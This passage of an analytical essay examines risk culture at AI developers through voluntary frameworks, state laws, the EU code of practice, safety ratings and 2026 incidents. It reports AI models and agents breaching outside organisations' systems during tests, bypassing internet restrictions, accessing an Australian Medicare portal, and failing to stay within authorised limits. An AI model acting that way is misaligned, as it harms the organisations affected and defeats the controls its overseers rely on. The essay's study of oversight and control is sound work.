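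| Banking Standards Board | A subscription | The board's survey, with private results | Nothing formal |
| AI RMF | None | Nobody, unless the company arranges it | Nothing |

NIST does not test companies before they adopt the framework, certify them, audit them or exclude anyone. It cannot discipline a company that falsely claims to follow the framework. There is no list of adopters, so nobody could repeat King and Lenox's comparison of members with non-members. That comparison was possible only because membership was known and American law required plants to report their emissions.

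In the Playbook entries for Govern 1, NIST suggests that organisations regularly review whether their risk management works and name the people responsible for corrections. These suggestions go beyond keeping records, but the company chooses the reviewers and decides what counts as working. A company that already wants to know whether its risk management works will probably appoint good reviewers.

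Because adoption is free, it is also weak evidence of how careful the adopter is. A certificate that costs money and requires an audit may put off some careless firms, and American workplaces with OHSAS 18001 were safer than average even before they were certified. But a careless AI developer can announce that it follows the framework as easily as a careful one. Customers can make adoption somewhat more informative by asking for evidence in their contracts and cancelling if the supplier cannot provide it.

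### Legal credit in Colorado and Texas

Some American states have given companies a legal reason to follow the framework. Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. It required companies using these systems to run a risk management programme, and named the AI RMF as one standard for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company accused of breaking the act would also have a defence if it had found the violation through testing, feedback or internal review, corrected it, and otherwise complied with the framework or an equivalent.

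Legislators postponed the act's start from February to the end of June 2026, and in 2026 they took up a narrower replacement focused on consumer notices and explanations. The 2024 text is therefore not reliable protection for a company, but it remains the clearest example of how a legislature can turn a voluntary framework into a legal benchmark.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. One defence protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to the AI RMF, or with another recognised framework. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and he must give companies 60 days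 to correct a violation before suing.

Under both laws, a company can use these defences only if it has found the violation, which gives it an incentive to test its systems and listen to complaints. The EPA offers a similar incentive to companies that police themselves. But Short and Toffel found that companies' promises to regulate themselves worked better under close surveillance, and neither state has inspectors who routinely visit AI companies.

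The laws also make documents more valuable. It is unclear what "substantially complies" means for a framework whose users may choose among the items, so a cautious lawyer would prepare a table matching every item to a company document. For Govern 4.1, the document might be a policy that encourages staff to question decisions. The lawyer would need this policy whether or not anyone had ever questioned a decision, and could have it ready within a week.

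Courts might examine the conduct behind the table, but experience with employment law gives reason to doubt that they would. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues examined more than a thousand American federal decisions on workplace discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether the procedures and policies worked. Legislators could reduce the same risk for AI by making the credit depend on conduct. For example, a company might have to show what its reviewers had objected to and what it did in response.

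### What documents are good for

Documents can change what people do, even when a company wrote them for the wrong reasons. A tester who objects to a release on her own authority risks looking like a troublemaker. If a policy says that no release may go ahead until an independent reviewer has approved the test results, she can ask where the approval is. To ignore her, the manager has to break a written rule, which he may have to explain later.

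A document also lets outsiders compare what a company did with what it promised. Without a written promise, a regulator or court would first have to establish what the company should have done. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public claim about safety practices may count as deception. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

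NIST warns in the Playbook that without policies, risk management can vary from one person to the next. It also suggests that people may feel more responsible for their work if their names and contact details are on it. The missing bolts at Boeing also suggest that documents can affect conduct, because with a record of the repair, the next shift would have known that somebody needed to inspect the panel.

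A policy that exists only on paper can also start to change conduct when a new manager enforces it. "The Myth Incarnate" (2010), by the sociologist Tim Hallett, describes an American primary school where teachers had long worked as they liked despite official accountability rules. When a new principal began to enforce the rules, turmoil followed, and teachers complained that they no longer knew what was expected of them. Bringing practice into line with the rules was possible but unpleasant, and it took someone with authority who wanted to do it.

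The benefit depends on the wording. "We encourage constructive challenge" gives the tester nothing to demand, because no manager can clearly breach it. She can demand much more under a rule that names the reviewer, lets the reviewer refuse, and requires anyone who overrules the refusal to give a written reason. But such a rule also creates evidence that a plaintiff could use against the company, so its lawyers may prefer the vaguer sentence. A company could cite either one under Govern 4.1.

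## What is known about risk culture inside AI developers?

The most detailed official description of a good risk culture at an AI company comes from the European Union. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms that such models could cause. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, keeps a copy of the part that covers these models, the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

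Under Measure 8.3 of the code, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. This is a more modest aim than NIST's safety-first mindset, since someone who takes a balanced approach may decide that a danger is worth accepting. But the code lists seven examples of what an assessor might look for. The table sorts them by the kind of evidence they call for and shows how a company with a poor culture could still appear to satisfy each one.

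| Example in Measure 8.3 | Kind of evidence | How a company with a poor culture could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Documents and conduct | The chief executive presents the framework once and ignores it afterwards |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Conduct | Managers listen to every objection and never change a decision |
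| Incentives and independence discourage staff from taking excessive risks | Documents and conduct | Safety staff have their own reporting line, but launches raise the value of their shares |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Perceptions | Frightened staff do not reply, or give safe answers |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and managers act on reports appropriately | Conduct | Staff report small matters and keep quiet about serious ones |
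| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Documents | Someone sends an annual email |
| The company does not retaliate against people who take information about systemic risks outside it | Conduct | Nobody has dared to try |

Five of the seven examples concern conduct at least in part, compared with one of NIST's five documentation questions for Govern 4.1. The example on reporting channels is the most useful because it covers both whether staff report problems and what managers do next. It is also the only one that directly addresses the feeling that reporting is futile. The example on retaliation leaves out the most common case, a tester who tells only her manager.

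A signatory need not satisfy all seven, because they are examples joined by "and/or". Measure 8.1, which covers who is responsible for what, is stricter. It lists conditions under which a company can presume that it has done enough. One condition is that a large company must have an executive who monitors systemic risk and does not also run research or product development. Culture has no such test, so a company cannot tell from the text which of the seven examples would be enough, or how many.

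The provisions on responsibility and resources may therefore improve risk culture more than Measure 8.3 itself. Measure 8.2 requires that the people who manage systemic risk receive appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. These resources, together with an executive who is not responsible for product launches, provide much of the competence and independence that effective challenge requires. Effective challenge also requires the standing to change a decision, which the provisions do not guarantee because Measure 8.1 does not mention a power to stop a release.

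### What signatories have to disclose

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but have to demonstrate compliance by other means.

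The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these providers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, gain access to a model and order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). AI Frontiers' guest commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argued that the code gave developers a powerful incentive to adopt "measurably safer practices". That claim is more plausible for model testing than for culture, which is hard to measure and which the Act itself does not require. The Commission's AI Office could probably act on a weak culture only by linking it to a failure to assess or reduce a particular risk, a constraint that European bank supervisors also face.

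The AI Office can see far more than the public. Signatories must keep track of their processes and key decisions on systemic risk and give this information to the office on request. The public gets only summaries of safety frameworks and of reports on particular models, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Measure 10.2, on public transparency, does not require signatories to publish staff surveys or the number of concerns employees raised.

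A company could still discuss culture in its framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an outline of a framework based on the code, with the heading "Promotion of a healthy risk culture" (METR, 2025). Under that heading, a company could report how many staff had objected to a release and what happened next, or it could simply repeat the seven examples.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) checked nine companies for regular measures of how well their whistleblowing systems worked, such as retaliation incidents, the time taken to investigate and how satisfied the people who reported were. All nine scored zero out of ten, including five that had signed at least the code's safety chapter. The institute also gives a zero when it has no information, so some companies may keep these figures without sharing them, and the AI Office could ask for them.

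### Grading companies from the outside

The index is the best-known regular assessment of AI developers, and its fourth edition came out in July 2026. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to corporate governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded only the areas they knew about and decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). The other five scored below 1, and three of them, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed.

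One indicator directly concerns culture and covers whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear and expect a response. The evidence includes known whistleblowing cases, agreements that restrict what staff may say, leaders' reactions to dissent, leaks, and resignations over safety. Most of this evidence concerns conduct, and it includes only conduct that became public.

The Future of Life Institute's best practice for this indicator is that at least 70 per cent of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and that there has been no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. The invented developer, at 80 per cent, would pass the survey test even though seven of its twelve testers were uneasy. Best practice also includes few leaks, on the theory that a healthy company deals with problems internally. But a company may also have few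 leaks because its staff are afraid of the legal department.

A separate indicator covers the quality of whistleblowing policies, which staff scored from 0 to 10 on 29 points. The table shows these scores, the governance grades and the institute's findings about conduct for the five companies where the institute reported something specific.

| Company | Score for policy | Grade for governance | Publicly reported conduct |
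|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | B | No known case of retaliation since the summer 2025 edition |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | C− | Complaints of retaliation, and dissent over military contracts |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | C | The disputed dismissal of a senior safety executive |
| Meta | 4.7 | D+ | Enforcement of an agreement not to criticise the company |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | D− | Retaliation against someone who reported a sexual assault |

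The three best policies are almost equally good as written, but the governance grades range from B to C−. Reviewers also considered each company's legal structure, so conduct does not explain the whole difference. Still, they wrote that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Sull and colleagues found something similar when they compared companies' stated values with employees' reviews.

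Reviewers disagreed about how to assess companies with no reported retaliation against dissenters. Some thought there was not much to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the lack of reports. Such a company may treat dissenters well, have no dissenters, or operate where the press is unlikely to hear about retaliation.

The institute acknowledges that its reliance on documents "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It cannot verify what companies report, so it has to assume they are telling the truth. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly describes the grades as based largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, which asked about matters they had not made public. A low grade can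 therefore mean that a company is careless or that it is secretive.

The grades also depend on who awards them. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the reviewers agreed. It also campaigns on the subject it grades, and one indicator is whether a company supports prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still have an excellent risk culture. Mistral, which publishes models for others to download and modify, told AFP that the method did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This objection may be fair for safeguards against misuse, but it does not explain why Mistral would lack a public whistleblower policy.

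Other ratings rely even more heavily on documents. SaferAI, a non-profit, assesses companies' published safety frameworks under four headings, one of which includes a safety-oriented culture. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for part of its index, but its own reviewers do the scoring. They gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C. Like the 75 per cent that one policy received for a strong risk culture, such a rating reflects what a company has written about its culture.

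*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was little more than half. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in public, so those zeros may be weak evidence of how well they protect the weights.

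The most useful published evidence may be about who has the power to stop a release. OpenAI's framework allows its leaders to override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. Outside reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' consent, and they found no board power over releases in Meta's framework. These findings matter for effective challenge because they show whether an internal reviewer has any formal means of stopping a launch. Since they come from documents, they do not show how often executives overrule their reviewers, if they ever do.

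### Anthropic's broken pledge and its pause

Costly delays are better evidence of a company's priorities than its documents. Several developers had promised to stop if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, but Anthropic dropped its version of this pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges.

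One reviewer for the index thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Competition is the obvious explanation, but it fits two opposite judgements of the company's culture. Anthropic may have cared less about safety once it became a competitive disadvantage. Or its leaders may have concluded that pausing alone would let a less careful company take the lead, and chosen to withdraw a promise they no longer expected to keep. Only people inside the company know whether its safety staff agreed with the decision, and whether anyone who disagreed had a chance to change it.

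Six months later Anthropic did pause some of its work. During tests, its models had reached outside organisations' systems without authorisation, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* counts four cases that Anthropic has disclosed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August, describes how the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to other work in response.

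Anthropic weakened its written commitment and then acted more cautiously, the reverse of the usual form of decoupling. Someone who scored only the company's documents would have missed the more cautious conduct. Moving 150 engineers is also hard to dismiss as symbolism, because their former teams had to do without them.

But a company with a mediocre culture might have done the same. Anthropic had disclosed the first three cases at the end of July, so customers, officials and journalists were already asking what it would do about them. The organisations whose systems its models had entered might have sued. OpenAI had announced its own pause on 18 August, and if the two pauses overlapped, neither company lost as much ground to the other. The European Commission had also gained its enforcement powers that month.

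The pause came after the accidents, when the danger was no longer in dispute. What happened earlier is a better test of a critical-thinking mindset. The first incidents were in April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If an engineer noticed something odd then and her manager investigated at once, the company's culture worked even though the tests had gone wrong. If she noticed but chose not to mention it, reassigning 150 engineers would not solve the problem. An outsider would need the internal messages from those months to know which happened.

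### OpenAI's caution and its delay

OpenAI made several costly decisions within a few weeks. It recounts in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training again. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI then shelved a model planned for release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

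The shelved release is the best evidence of effective challenge at any of these companies in 2026. Managers acted on a bad test result even though a lot of money was at stake. They also acted before the public had used the model, whereas the pauses followed incidents.

The delay is still one decision, and OpenAI had other reasons to make it. After a summer of bad publicity, another incident would have been unusually damaging. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, and business customers may refuse to trust it with their systems. To judge the culture, one would need to know how OpenAI treated similar test results before July, when the publicity was milder, and whether the testers had to fight for the delay. A culture in which testers win after a long argument is more fragile than one in which managers expect to hear from them.

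The September pause is harder to interpret because news agencies disagree about what prompted it. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the trigger to 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer. OpenAI acted within days if the first account is right, but waited for weeks if the second is, in which case publicity may have played a larger part in its decision.

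OpenAI was much slower to tell outsiders about another incident. It learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. OpenAI later called its response "not good enough".

The EU code does not govern reports to Australia, but it offers a standard for comparison. Signatories must first report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They can report before they know the cause and add details later. It is debatable whether the access to Medicare's portal would have counted as a serious breach, but the principle of reporting before knowing everything applies to any incident that affects somebody else.

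The delay could be due to fear of embarrassment, confusion about who was responsible for telling a foreign government, or staff wanting to confirm the facts first. Each would call for a different remedy. The members of the inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, who could read the bank's papers and question its executives, found unclear responsibility and slow reporting of bad news. People outside OpenAI cannot tell from the dates alone whether the news took weeks to reach an executive or an executive withheld it for that long.

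OpenAI's admission of fault is mildly encouraging, because an organisation that defends every decision is unlikely to learn from them. But companies also apologise when public criticism leaves them little choice. If OpenAI told the next affected government within days, that would be stronger evidence.

In August, OpenAI was holding back valuable training while a government did not yet know about an incident that concerned it. A company's engineers can be quick to stop a training run that worries them even if its lawyers are slow to share bad news. A single grade for the company's culture would hide this difference. The Baker Panel found a similar split between managers and maintenance workers at BP's Cherry Point refinery.

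### A letter with 1,100 signatures

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Two years earlier, only 13 current and former employees had signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The increase suggests that speaking publicly has become less frightening, at least on some subjects, and an employee who signs with a thousand colleagues is much harder to punish than one who signs with twelve.

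The companies' endorsements make the letter weaker evidence of courage, because signing a letter that your employer supports carries little risk, and an ambitious employee might sign to please a manager. It would help to know how many people signed before the companies gave their support. It would also help to know the size of the group they came from, since 1,100 could be most of the people who work on safety or a small fraction of all staff.

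A letter about the whole industry also doesn't show how a company treats objections to its own products. Anthropic and OpenAI could sincerely welcome the letter and still resent a tester who wants to delay next week's release. Executives have a commercial reason to support proposals that would also bind their competitors, whereas the tester is asking her company to act alone. The Future of Life Institute notes that when Anthropic and OpenAI supported the option of slowing down or pausing in 2026, they made it conditional on other well-resourced companies stopping at the same time.

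### What the White House accord has led to

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it enters other systems without permission.
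- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The arrangement is close to the three lines of defence, with an outside auditor and a board committee added. The companies promised more than adopters of the AI RMF do, since that framework involves no auditor. But they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose an undemanding auditor, as some members of Responsible Care may have done.

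The administration then set up a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm describes the accord as a lighter approach than a June order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. The president called the accord's approach "self-policing".

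The first deadlines came from a 3 December meeting between task force members and the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from a White House statement. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim to" have the board committees meet to review compliance.

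Setting dates makes the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It also favours the parts of the accord that are quickest to document. A company can appoint a team in four weeks, but finding out whether the team's objections make any difference takes longer. The auditors are more likely to find out if they read past release decisions and speak to the people who tested the models, as the Baker Panel's staff spoke to refinery workers. The accord lets the companies and the auditors they pay decide whether to do this.

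None of the four layers covers pay, retaliation or how employees raise concerns. The board committee will hear from the people who run the controls and from the auditors. It will learn of a tester's concern only if she tells one of them and that person includes it in a report.
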